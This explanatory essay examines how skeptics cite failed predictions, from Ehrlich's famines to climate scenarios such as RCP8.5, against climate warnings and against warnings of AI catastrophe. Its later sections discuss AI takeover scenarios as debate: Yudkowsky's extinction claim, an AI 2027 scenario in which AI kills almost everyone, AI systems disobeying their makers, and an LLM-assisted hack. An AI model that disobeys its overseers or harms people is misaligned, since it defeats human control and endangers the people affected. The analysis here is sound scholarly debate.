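| New ice age "coming fast" (1974) | Guardian reporter | News story about satellite pictures | Cooling | Failed |
| "The Cooling" (1976) | Lowell Ponte, writer | Popular book | Cooling | Failed |
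| More regional drought in the 1990s (1988) | James Hansen, NASA | Climate model result | Warming | Failed in the Midwest |
| Seas "obliterate" nations by 2000 (1989) | Noel Brown, UN official | Press interview | Warming | Date misread |
| Children won't know snow (2000) | David Viner, climate scientist | Remark in a newspaper | Warming | Failed |
| Ice-free Arctic by 2018 (2008) | James Hansen, NASA | Remark to a news agency | Warming | Failed |
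| 50 days to save the planet (2009) | Gordon Brown, British prime minister | Speech | Warming | Deadline for a treaty |
| Ice-free Arctic by 2016 (2013) | Wieslaw Maslowski, US Naval Postgraduate School | Published paper | Warming | Failed |

Eight of the ten predictions failed, so Ebell and Milloy were mostly right about the outcomes. In one clear case, Viner told The Independent in 2000 that winter snowfall in Britain would become very rare within a few years, but in January 2010 snow covered almost the whole country. However, only two of the ten predictions, Hansen's drought forecast and Maslowski's estimate for Arctic ice, came from climate research. Most of the others were remarks to reporters, including two by Ehrlich, who did not study the climate.

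The other two entries are deadlines for action. In 1989 Noel Brown, who ran the New York office of the UN Environment Programme, told the Associated Press that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if governments did not reverse global warming by 2000. That year was the deadline for acting, like the five years in Greta Thunberg's tweet, but the list gives it as the date by which the nations would disappear. Gordon Brown's 50 days were the time left before a climate summit in Copenhagen. Such deadlines also deserve some criticism, because politicians and activists often let one pass and announce another without explaining whether it is now too late.

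Several headings outside the sample change what the speaker said or count a prediction too early:

- "Ice age by 2000" comes from a 1970 Boston Globe article in which a pollution expert spoke of the first third of the 21st century.
- "New ice age by 2070" is not due for more than 40 years.
- "Everyone will disappear in a cloud of blue steam by 1989" omits Ehrlich's condition, "unless we are extremely lucky." Milloy included those words in The Western Journal's *Paul Ehrlich's 'Population Bomb' Failure Shows the Dangers of Scientific Alarmism*, but still wrote that Ehrlich had predicted "complete doom."
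- "Britain to have Siberian climate by 2020" comes from a study for the Pentagon whose authors were deliberately imagining an extreme case.

Some of the rebuttals are also wrong. Ebell and Milloy answered Hansen by writing that the last really dry year in the Midwest was 1988, but a severe drought in 2012 badly damaged the region's corn crop. They also dismissed a 1974 warning about the ozone layer because no "great peril to life" had followed. But governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying ozone. The warning was self-defeating, meaning it looks false afterwards because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn't the First Earth Day's Predictions Come True?* applies this explanation to some of the 1970 forecasts but says others rested on "faulty logic."

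### Trump at Davos and the United Nations

Four months after the list appeared, President Trump used the argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the White House transcript, he urged his audience to reject "the perennial prophets of doom," whom he called heirs of "yesterday's foolish fortune-tellers." He gave three examples: an overpopulation crisis predicted in the 1960s, mass starvation in the 1970s and the end of oil in the 1990s. He said "these alarmists" always demand absolute power over people's lives.

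The passage does not mention climate change, but few listeners could have missed that Trump was talking about it. As the World Economic Forum's *At Davos, Trump urges the world to ignore the 'prophets of doom'* (2020) noted, climate was a main theme of the meeting, and Thunberg was about to speak at a session called Averting a Climate Apocalypse. Trump concluded that governments should cut regulation, produce more energy and trust technology, but he also announced that the United States would join an initiative to plant a trillion trees.

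All three of his examples are forecasts of scarcity, which Julian Simon's price mechanism can relieve. But carbon dioxide is a waste gas, and unless a government sets a price on it, no price rises as it builds up in the air. Finding more oil than people expected also leaves more to burn. So the failure of these forecasts is weak evidence about whether markets will limit warming without a climate policy.

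Trump also credited a "growing and vibrant market economy" with the creativity to overcome any challenge, and named high-yield wheat among the breakthroughs of the 20th century. Norman Borlaug bred that wheat in a program set up by the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government, and the Indian government imported the seed in bulk. The wheat is good evidence that technology can prove a gloomy forecast wrong, but it does little to show that markets will do so without help from governments or foundations.

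Trump returned to the argument at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Axios' *"Greatest con job"* (2025) quotes him saying that the climate predictions of the United Nations and many others "were wrong" and that "stupid people" had made them. He was blunter about policy than he had been at Davos, saying that countries would fail if they did not get away from the "green energy scam."

This time Trump cited two UN officials. He repeated Noel Brown's 1989 remark, with the same mistake about the date, and a 1982 warning by Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, of an irreversible catastrophe by 2000. Trump presented Tolba's warning as a prediction about climate change, but Tolba was speaking about environmental damage in general, and about what would happen if governments kept to their existing policies. Governments changed course far less than he asked, and the catastrophe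 still did not occur by 2000, so it is fair to count his forecast as a failure.

Heated's *Trump delivers dumbest climate speech of all time* replied that Tolba was "mostly right" apart from the timing, but this is a weak defense because his forecast included a date. The article also claims that the ocean is already swallowing low-lying nations such as Tuvalu. In 2018 Paul Kench and colleagues reported that Tuvalu's land area had grown by 2.9 percent between 1971 and 2014 even though the sea there was rising, because waves piled up sediment on its shores. The islands are still in danger, since floods and salt can make land unusable long before it disappears, but Heated's reply exaggerates what has happened so far.

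### Lomborg's version

Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, draws a different policy conclusion from many of the same failures. In a New York Post column after the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, he reviewed 50 years of last-chance warnings, including a UN official's statement in 1972 that the world had ten years to avoid catastrophe, Tolba's 1982 prediction and *The Limits to Growth*. In a 2024 Wall Street Journal column, he turned to newer examples, including the predicted decline of polar bears and death of the Great Barrier Reef.

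Lomborg accepts that people are warming the planet and that the damage will be real. He argues, in these columns and in others through 2025, that fear leads governments to pay for expensive emissions cuts that achieve little. He would rather they put much more money into research on cheap clean energy, adapt to the warming that comes, and spend more on poverty and disease. Trump starts from a similar list of failed predictions but wants more oil drilling. Neither man's policy follows from the failed predictions alone, because each also depends on premises about costs.

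Optimists' forecasts have sometimes been wrong too. In *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), Lomborg expected the price of oil to fall back to the low $20s a barrel and stay near there until 2020, but it passed $140 in 2008. Anyone who rejects environmentalists' warnings because of their record should judge optimists' reassurances the same way.

### How common is the charge of alarmism?

Ehrlich's death prompted a new round of such articles. In *The Paul Ehrlich Bomb Part I*, Robson argued that "the same kinds of people, and often the same people" who believed Ehrlich now believe in climate alarmism, and that the proposed solutions always take freedoms away from ordinary people. *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism* (Defant, 2026) began with Ehrlich and went on to resources, global cooling, sea level and polar bears. The climate-skeptic site Watts Up With That? keeps a running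 list called *Failed Climate Prediction Timeline*.

In the 2018 working paper *The Commonplaces of Environmental Scepticism*, Douglas tried to explain why such arguments appeal to people. He read books, speeches and interviews from four decades, most of them by people with links to skeptical think tanks, and looked for "commonplaces," the values and assumptions that a speaker expects an audience to share. Douglas is open about being an environmentalist, but he set aside whether the skeptics were correct to work out what they were defending.

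He treated the argument from failed predictions as an instance of the commonplace that common sense and historical experience are the best guides to the future. As evidence, skeptics cite the material progress that people have seen for themselves, and they contrast it with predictions, which nobody can see. For example, the economists Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek wrote in 2001 that apocalyptic prophecies about the environment would all prove false, as they always had. The critic Clive James wrote that Ehrlich had predicted mass death by cold and then by heat, and "he is always Professor Ehrlich."

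Douglas also found odd reasoning at the start of *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, where Lomborg quotes Simon's prediction that living conditions would keep improving and that many people would go on saying they were getting worse. Each new warning fulfills half of this prediction, so the warning itself starts to look like a reason to dismiss it. But people would also issue warnings if conditions were about to get worse, so the warnings cannot show that Simon was right.

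Douglas concluded that skeptics are defending a whole view of modern life, in which human ingenuity has no limit and progress need never end. His paper explains well how the arguments fit together, but it can't show how common any of them is, because he chose the texts by judgment and did not count anything.

Other researchers have counted how often contrarians make different kinds of claims. In 2021 Travis Coan and colleagues trained a computer model to sort the claims in about 255,000 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs had published since 1998. Attacks on the reliability of climate science and the climate movement were among the most common claims, especially on the blogs. In 2024 Cristian Rojas and colleagues applied a later version of the model to about 5 million tweets on climate and found that more than half of the contrarian claims attacked scientists,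 activists, politicians or other people involved. These categories combine charges of alarmism with charges of bias, hypocrisy and corruption, so the studies show that contrarians very often attack the people who warn about climate change, but not how often they cite a failed prediction when they do.

### Did scientists predict global cooling?

Opponents of climate action can use the seven entries on cooling to argue that climate scientists predicted an ice age in the 1970s and warming soon afterwards, so nobody should believe them now. Trump told the UN in 2025 that "it used to be global cooling," and a White House spokeswoman repeated the point when a reporter asked about the speech, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Takes His 'Green Energy Scam' Talk to the UN*.

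The Northern Hemisphere cooled slightly between the 1940s and the early 1970s. Scientists knew that the carbon dioxide people emit warms the planet, while the smoke and sulfur particles they emit cool it by reflecting sunlight. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated in the journal Science that a fourfold increase in particles could lower the global temperature by as much as 3.5°C. The Washington Post turned this calculation into the "new ice age" story on the Institute's list. Schneider later found, and acknowledged in print, that the calculation had overstated the cooling and understated the effect of carbon dioxide.

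Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck surveyed scientific papers from 1965 to 1979 that addressed where the climate was heading. Of 71 papers, 44 pointed to warming, 20 were neutral and 7 pointed to cooling. Other scientists cited the warming papers about six times as often as the cooling ones. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck published the count in 2008 to rebut the story of a cooling consensus, so their choices about which papers to include matter. But they listed the papers, so others can check them, and the gap between 44 and 7 is wide enough that reclassifying quite a few would not close it.

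In 2016 the skeptical blog NoTricksZone published a rival count of 285 papers that supposedly showed a cooling consensus. The count included papers that reported the cooling since the 1940s, or doubted the influence of carbon dioxide, but did not predict further cooling. A scientist in 1975 could accept the recent cooling and still expect warming to overtake it.

In the Institute's rebuttal of a 1978 headline about a cooling trend with "no end in sight," Ebell and Milloy cited satellite data showing a "slight warming trend" since 1979. This is awkward for the Institute's case, because cooling was the minority forecast in the 1970s and the same data are evidence that the majority forecast, warming, was right.

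### How have warming projections done?

In a 2020 paper, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error.

A projection can be wrong about how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which is a guess about human behavior, or about how strongly the temperature responds, which is physics. To separate the two, the researchers divided each projection's warming by its increase in forcing, the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They then compared this ratio with the same ratio for the real world. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

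Hansen's main projection from 1988 overstated the later warming by about half, mostly because he assumed that methane and ozone-destroying chemicals would increase faster than they did. But the ratio of warming to forcing in his model was about right.

Hausfather and his co-authors are climate scientists evaluating their own field's work, but anyone can check their figures against the published projections. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues also found that 63 to 83 percent of the projections Exxon's own scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate, even though the company publicly cast doubt on climate models for much of that period.

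The Institute has an entry called "Climate Model Failure," and models do have known faults. Most simulate faster warming in the air several kilometers above the tropics than satellites and weather balloons have measured. Their good record is for one quantity, average surface temperature, and does not automatically extend to forecasts of drought, ice, harvests or migration, which require many more assumptions.

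### The forecasts that advocates and scientists got wrong

Surveys of journals rebut the charge that climate science as a whole predicted cooling or got the warming wrong, but they don't address complaints about what the public was told. Most people never read the 71 papers in Peterson's survey, but many saw a magazine story about an ice age or heard a politician say how many months were left. Examples were not hard for the Institute to find. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University later collected 79 dated forecasts of climate catastrophe.

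Scientists share some of the responsibility for these failures with journalists and politicians. Viner was a climate scientist, as is Hansen, and Maslowski published his Arctic estimate in a scientific review. He estimated that the ocean would be nearly free of ice in late summer by 2016, plus or minus three years, by assuming that a steep recent decline in the ice's volume would continue at the same rate. Scientists conventionally call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometers of ice remain, and the lowest figure so far is about 3.4 million, in September 2012.

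Al Gore made the error worse at the Copenhagen summit in 2009, when he said there was a 75 percent chance of an ice-free Arctic summer within five to seven years and attributed the figure to Maslowski. Maslowski told The Times that he did not know where the number had come from and would never give such an exact probability. Two of the five entries on Arctic ice in the Institute's list, those for 2014 and 2016, originate in Maslowski's work.

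The forecasts on the list were much more extreme than the standard projections. In 2007 Julienne Stroeve and colleagues found that Arctic ice was shrinking faster than nearly all the main climate models had projected. So while Gore and others were predicting that the ice would vanish by the mid-2010s, the mainstream models were underestimating the loss. The list leaves out forecasts that proved too mild, so its readers would not learn this.

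### The dispute over the highest emissions scenario

In April 2026 climate researchers gave their critics a better example than most on the 2019 list. It concerns RCP8.5, an emissions scenario from 2011, and its successor SSP5-8.5. The 8.5 in both names is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square meter. RCP8.5 reaches that level with carbon dioxide emissions that triple by 2100 and coal use that grows fivefold.

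*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scenarios that climate models will use for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It says that the emission levels of the high-emissions scenario SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible," and attributes this to the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. According to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE" on May 17 and said that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

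The post treats a scenario as a forecast. Van Vuuren and colleagues define scenarios as plausible alternative descriptions of how the future may develop, given a consistent set of assumptions. A model run based on one answers a conditional question: if emissions follow this path, how much will the world warm? To forecast the chance of, say, more than 4°C of warming, one would also need the probability of each path:

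P(more than 4°C) = Σ P(more than 4°C | path) × P(path)

Climate models help to estimate what would happen on a given emissions path. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to estimate how probable each path is, because that requires judgments on which their field does not agree, and they call plausibility itself "a subjective judgment." Dropping SSP5-8.5 amounts to saying that the probability of that path is now close to zero, but it does not change how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause.

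The Trump administration had been more accurate in its May 2025 executive order on scientific standards. The order described RCP8.5 as a worst-case scenario based on highly unlikely assumptions, and objected to agencies presenting it as a likely outcome.

That objection is correct, and defenders of climate science find it the hardest to answer. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, explains that the scenario stood at about the 90th percentile of scenarios without new climate policy, so it was never the likely outcome even if governments did nothing. Yet many people portrayed it as "business as usual." The paper attributes this partly to poor communication between the energy modelers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Anyone who said the world was heading for the results of RCP8.5 had made a forecast, and critics can fairly count it as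 wrong. The correction was also slow. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario, and Hausfather and Glen Peters urged researchers in 2020 to stop treating it as the most likely outcome.

Using RCP8.5 as the baseline also overstates what climate policy has achieved. The new medium scenario, which extends current policies, leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, or 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues think policy and cheap solar power account for only about 0.7°C of that difference, because the average scenario without new policies would have led to about 3.5°C.

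High warming remains possible. The new top scenario assumes that governments roll back their climate policies, and it leads to warming of about 3.3°C (range 2.5°C to 4.4°C). The range is wide because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. A critic writing for AEI, a conservative think tank, objects that this scenario has had no formal plausibility test either and may repeat the old mistake. Van Vuuren and colleagues designed it to be "as high as plausible" and expect it to be less likely than the middle scenarios, so journalists and officials who call it business as usual would be making the same error.

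The researchers also dropped the most optimistic scenario. Emissions have stayed too high for too long, so none of the new scenarios is likely to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026) quotes the group's leader, Detlef van Vuuren, as saying that "we are in a much worse situation than we were in 15 years ago."

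## How have skeptics of AI risk used them?

AI risk skeptics doubt that advanced AI threatens catastrophe on the scale that others warn of. Some cite Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine, an example taken from the climate dispute, and others cite old fears of coffee, electricity or aerial bombing. Many also make a claim about the technology itself, and whether that claim is true doesn't depend on Ehrlich's predictions.

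### Yudkowsky as a second Ehrlich

The most detailed comparison is Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). Pessimists Archive collects newspaper clippings of old alarms about new inventions. Archie McKenzie's essay appeared in its newsletter on March 31, 2023, two days after Time published Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Human Progress (2023) republished the essay. The site's editor, Marian Tupy, reran Simon's wager.

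McKenzie opened with a line from a 1970 CBS broadcast in which Ehrlich said, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come," and said that readers could easily take it for Yudkowsky's. RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026) gives the rest of the sentence, in which Ehrlich defined the end as "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity." The full sentence is almost as dire, but it is plainly about resources. McKenzie then quoted Yudkowsky's view that, if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI, the "most likely result" is that "literally everyone on Earth will die." The quotation omits the words "under anything remotely like the current circumstances," marking the gap with an ellipsis. Unlike Ehrlich's prediction, Yudkowsky's was conditional and had no deadline.

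McKenzie compared the two men on four points. The first, that both were certain, is mostly fair, though Yudkowsky's "most likely" is a weaker claim than Ehrlich's "will." Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over, and Yudkowsky wrote that "I basically don't see on-model hopeful outcomes at this point," meaning that things would go well only if his understanding of AI was wrong.

McKenzie also called Ehrlich and Yudkowsky fatalists who think that "there's nothing you can do but wait for death." The charge fits their tone better than the policies they supported. Later in the essay, McKenzie objected to Yudkowsky's proposals that governments track every sale of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and destroy rogue data centers by airstrike. Fatalists don't usually propose such measures. Ehrlich wrote as if the famines were inevitable, but then campaigned for birth control for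 decades.

McKenzie's third point is that neither Ehrlich nor Yudkowsky would ever admit defeat. He quoted Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to not end before people conclude that the reason for expecting it to end was wrong. McKenzie asked for the latest date by which Yudkowsky would concede, and answered for him, "He won't ever." This is the best of the four points, because someone who never names a date can repeat a warning forever.

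The demand for a date is hard to meet, though. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tests forecasters by tying each forecast to a measurable outcome and a deadline. A correct forecast that everyone will die could not be confirmed this way, because nobody would be alive to check it. If people were still alive at the deadline, that would refute only a forecaster who had been certain they would die.

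Harford also described a partial solution. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Tetlock is part of, AI systems forecast smaller AI disasters as well, such as one that kills a thousand people or causes a billion pounds of damage. People can observe whether those happen, which may tell them something about the larger risks. The systems estimate the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050.

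Yudkowsky's claim gives no date, but it would still be proved wrong if someone built a superhuman AI in anything like current circumstances and people survived. A skeptic might reply that Yudkowsky could always deny that the AI was superhuman.

McKenzie ends by criticizing an open letter that Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had just signed, which asked for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems. He called the proposal "ethically ruinous" because a delay would mean the deaths of people whom AI-discovered drugs could have saved. He also compared the letter's supporters to the governments that adopted Ehrlich's ideas and brought in forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China.

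The history is a good reason to examine any policy proposed out of fear. But it can't show that the fear is mistaken, because a cruel or wasteful policy can be a response to a real danger. The comparison is also uneven, since the pause would have restricted a few companies, whereas the sterilizations violated the bodies of millions of mostly poor people. McKenzie credits Ehrlich with more influence over the two governments than the evidence supports.

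The essay uses a variant of the warner form of the argument, holding Ehrlich's failed forecasts against Yudkowsky. It includes only one remark by Yudkowsky with even a rough date, that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten," and those children are not yet old enough for kindergarten. Otherwise McKenzie relies on the two men's similar manner. That is weak evidence, because someone who was right about an approaching disaster would probably sound insistent too.

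### Chess, diminishing returns and the mechanism

Only one paragraph of McKenzie's essay is about how AI works. Yudkowsky had compared people fighting a hostile AI to "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15," a program far stronger than any human player. McKenzie replied that chess is a bad model for the world because it has fixed rules and equal sides and is easy for a computer to simulate. A program can therefore improve at chess by playing itself millions of times, but it can't practice taking over a country that way.

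McKenzie's objection shows that the chess analogy cannot prove Yudkowsky's case. But he did not answer the analogy's narrower point, that you can be confident of losing to a much better player without knowing which moves will beat you.

A reader who commented on the Pessimists Archive essay agreed that the world is messier than chess, and said this was why computers mastered chess decades ago but are not yet superhuman at everything. The reader added that AI could already do many tasks much less tidy than a board game. By October 2026 Harford could mention an "LLM-powered hack" of the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The hack was far less serious than defeating humanity, but it happened in the real world rather than in a game.

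McKenzie's second technical claim is that Yudkowsky wrongly assumes "no diminishing returns on intelligence." If each gain in intelligence brings a smaller gain in power, a system far smarter than people might be only somewhat more dangerous. The same reader answered that human evolution shows no sharp drop in returns near our level. A brain also has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a data center. The reader accepted that returns must diminish somewhere, but asked whether that happens before or after an AI can destroy the world.

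Neither McKenzie nor the reader had measurements. McKenzie made his claim in a parenthesis, and the reader was generalizing from one line of apes to machines built completely differently. Even so, whether Yudkowsky is right depends far more on the answer than on anything about Ehrlich.

Ehrlich and Yudkowsky also predicted harm from different causes. Ehrlich expected food shortages, but plant breeders and farmers produced more food. McKenzie drew the lesson that "we can innovate out of resource scarcity." In Yudkowsky's scenario, the danger comes from innovation itself, because it produces an opponent that can outthink the people trying to stop it. More inventors would not necessarily help and might bring the danger closer.

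A skeptic could look for a similar corrective in AI. Companies lose customers if their systems disobey instructions, so they have a commercial reason to fund research on controlling those systems. Judging whether that research will keep pace with the systems requires evidence about AI companies, which the Green Revolution does not provide.

### Coffee and other old fears

Some skeptics cite Pessimists Archive, a site that collects clippings of past alarm over new technologies, rather than Ehrlich's predictions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a June 2023 essay that the history of such panics "makes the pattern vividly clear" and that "this present panic is not even the first for AI." The site now displays these lines among its endorsements. The computer scientist Andrew Ng praised it for documenting alarm over electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio, and wondered whether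 it would one day feature statements about AI and human extinction.

These are examples of the class form, with alarms about new technology as the reference class. Andreessen granted that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about, and he argued separately that AI is code with no desires of its own, so it will not want to kill anyone. Ng assumed that the alarm would die down. Neither can get a base rate from the archive, because it collects alarms over what Ng called "beneficial innovations" and so leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol.

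Old warnings are more useful against smaller worries about AI than against predictions of catastrophe. For example, The Strategy Unit's *We've Been Here Before* (2026) places an old clipping about whether desktop publishing was harming students' writing beside today's complaints about "AI slop."

In 2024 Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer, argued at length that people once feared coffee as they now fear AI. He wrote that "Kings and queens saw coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution," a line the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quoted on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, made the same comparison, according to the blogger algon33.

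This is also the class form of the argument, but the class is now wide enough to include warnings about coffee. The comparison contains no claim about how AI works, so it rests entirely on the history, which is shaky. Charles II of England tried to close the coffeehouses in 1675 because he thought their customers were spreading sedition. In July 1789, the journalist Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café two days before the storming of the Bastille. Alexander, who rejected the whole argument, added in a footnote that the monarchs had a point, since coffeehouse organizing had contributed to revolutions in both England and France.

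algon33 extended this reply to other technologies: machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make memorization less valuable. "The doomers were right," the post concludes, although it concedes that they exaggerated and that most of the changes were worth it. Some of its examples are weaker, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, for which it offers no evidence.

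Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* gives a better example, de Strata, a monk and scribe who attacked the printing press partly because he feared for his living. The article points out that such complaints have mostly failed to stop a new technology from spreading. But they can still be correct, as the fear of losing work was for many scribes.

Several of these fears were partly right, usually about a loss to a particular group. That weakens the coffee comparison but gives little support to warnings of extinction. Coffeehouses were bad for some kings and good for many other people, so a historian can weigh the harm against the benefit. If AI killed everyone, no one would be left to enjoy its benefits.

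Readers of Astral Codex Ten tried to find a better argument behind the coffee comparison. One suggested that skeptics are using a rule of thumb that when people stand to gain from frightening you, the threat usually doesn't materialize. This is a version of the warner form based on motives instead of past forecasts. It has some force against AI companies, which gain attention when people believe their products are immensely powerful, but less against someone like Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job at one.

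Another reader thought that moral panics usually begin with high-status people who know little about the subject. That would not explain the warnings about AI from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are leading researchers in the field. The reader saw a closer precedent in the Manhattan Project scientists who warned that nuclear weapons might lead to human extinction. Those weapons have not killed everyone either, but few people consider that warning comparable to the fear of coffee.

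### Palladium's social pattern

Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay for Palladium uses history more carefully. He asked when people began to expect technology to destroy civilization and found almost no such fear during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s British intellectuals discussed what would happen when the coal ran out, but the public took little notice. The fear became popular only after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. Civilization survived the Second World War, which by Landau-Taylor's estimate killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century.

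He thinks that popular fears of this kind usually develop in the same way:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound, given their assumptions.
2. Some of them describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the qualifications.
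4. After 20 or 30 years without a disaster, most people lose interest.

For the second step he cites a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra acknowledged that she had assumed a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyze. He also cites *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project. A note added later explained that 2027 was only the writers' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person. Their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

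His independent claim about AI is that its critics have made "an unjustified leap" from showing that a catastrophe is possible to saying that it will happen soon. He mainly disputes the timing and does not argue that superhuman AI would be safe. He calls the idea that intelligent nonhuman minds would naturally compete with humanity "obvious," so he accepts much more of Yudkowsky's position than McKenzie does.

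Most of Landau-Taylor's essay is history, but his conclusion depends on little of it. If people readily believe stories about the end of the world, the popularity of such a story is weak evidence that it is true. This claim is more modest than the class form of the argument, which says that the new warning is probably false. Landau-Taylor says only that readers should insist on a complete argument and judge predictions "on their technical merits." He leaves open whether the danger is five years away or five hundred.

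The last of his four steps also weakens the skeptics' case. He writes that people drift away from these fears without anyone refuting the core argument, so their loss of interest is not evidence that the danger was imaginary.

Some of the history Landau-Taylor recounts in Palladium supports the people who gave the warnings. He credits a few interwar writers with foreseeing the bombing of cities, although they overestimated its effects. He also says that "the normal operation of industry" was able to solve pollution, but explains that most wealthy countries made companies install the necessary equipment. Public alarm helped bring in those laws, so pollution is a poor example of a fear that people could safely have ignored.

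His weakest claim is that the numerical models behind such warnings have "no value whatsoever" for predicting the future. Many AI forecasts do depend on guesses, but he does not examine how fast the systems have been improving, the evidence most relevant to his complaint about timing. Readers had noticed a similar gap in his earlier essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, and one of them asked on the forum LessWrong why it hardly mentioned AI safety research.

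*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* gives a related explanation, in which fears of extinction spike after rapid changes in science, technology and geopolitics and fade as people get used to them. On this account, people are responding to something real. They began to fear nuclear war because governments had built nuclear weapons, and the weapons were no less destructive after the fear faded.

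### Columns and newsletters in 2026

Ehrlich's death in March 2026 gave writers an occasion to compare him with AI's critics. In Faster, Please!'s *America's worst public intellectual, RIP*, James Pethokoukis asked readers to imagine Yudkowsky talking seriously with Jimmy Fallon on The Tonight Show once or twice a year for a decade, before an audience of 10 or 15 million, as Ehrlich had done with Johnny Carson. He wrote that the prospect would be unlikely to make "the technology's advocates, such as me, sleep easier." Pethokoukis worries that people will listen to the new warning, whereas the usual argument about audiences is that they have stopped listening. His comparison gives readers no reason to disbelieve Yudkowsky unless they already think he is wrong.

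A month earlier, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer had used a different precedent, the "wild predictions made by esteemed scientists" about the Human Genome Project. He wrote that predictions about AI are likewise "irresponsible, sensationalistic, and very unlikely to come true." This is the class form of the argument, but its reference class is scientific hype in general, because the genome predictions were mostly promises of cures. If that is the right class, the argument counts against promises of an AI utopia as much as against warnings of doom.

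DeBoer also had a rule, "prove, don't predict," by which he would take extreme claims about AI seriously only when someone could show him the effects now. That rule works well for a product launch but badly for a warning, which is meant to let people act before the harm occurs.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quoted the writer Casey Mock's charge that the doomers' own forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception." This is the warner form in its proper sense because it judges people by their own predictions, unlike the Issues & Insights editorial that compared Coxon with Ehrlich.

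*'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) compares AI to a more recent scare in its headline, though Lind first makes a separate argument that existing laws, with some modifications, are adequate to deal with AI. The New York Times essay reported by Antena 3 also grouped Covid with AI and climate alarm, although it allowed that some panics would prove more farsighted than others. Governments may have overreacted to Covid in some ways, but it is an odd example of a failed warning because the official death toll is about 7 million and the true number is probably much higher.

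*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) takes its title from a comic song about nuclear war that Tom Lehrer performed in 1959. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had been comparing newer fears to earlier predictions of catastrophe for years. In a 2018 article, he listed "civilization-ending overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war" before turning to newer fears such as robots that enslave us. The article also likened some of the newer threats to the Y2K bug, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Harvard psychologist*.

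In the November 2026 essay, Pinker gave 2027 as the most likely year according to *AI 2027* and remarked that it was "about six weeks from now." He was discussing the chance of human extinction, but the note to *AI 2027* refers to the year in which someone builds AGI. In the scenario, the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, a date included in the passage Pinker quotes at the top of his essay. Critics of climate warnings misread Noel Brown's date in a similar way.

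Pinker also makes a technical argument that does not depend on this history. He holds that intelligence is not a single quantity that can increase without limit, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his case requires only that. This is a good answer to Pinker's claims about the nature of intelligence. It does not address his point about observation and experiment, because a very intelligent AI might still have to wait months for the results of an experiment.

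### Did Ehrlich have the experts on his side?

AI's critics often reply that Ehrlich is a poor comparison because the people warning about AI include some who built it. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable." According to Harford, Hinton added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate."

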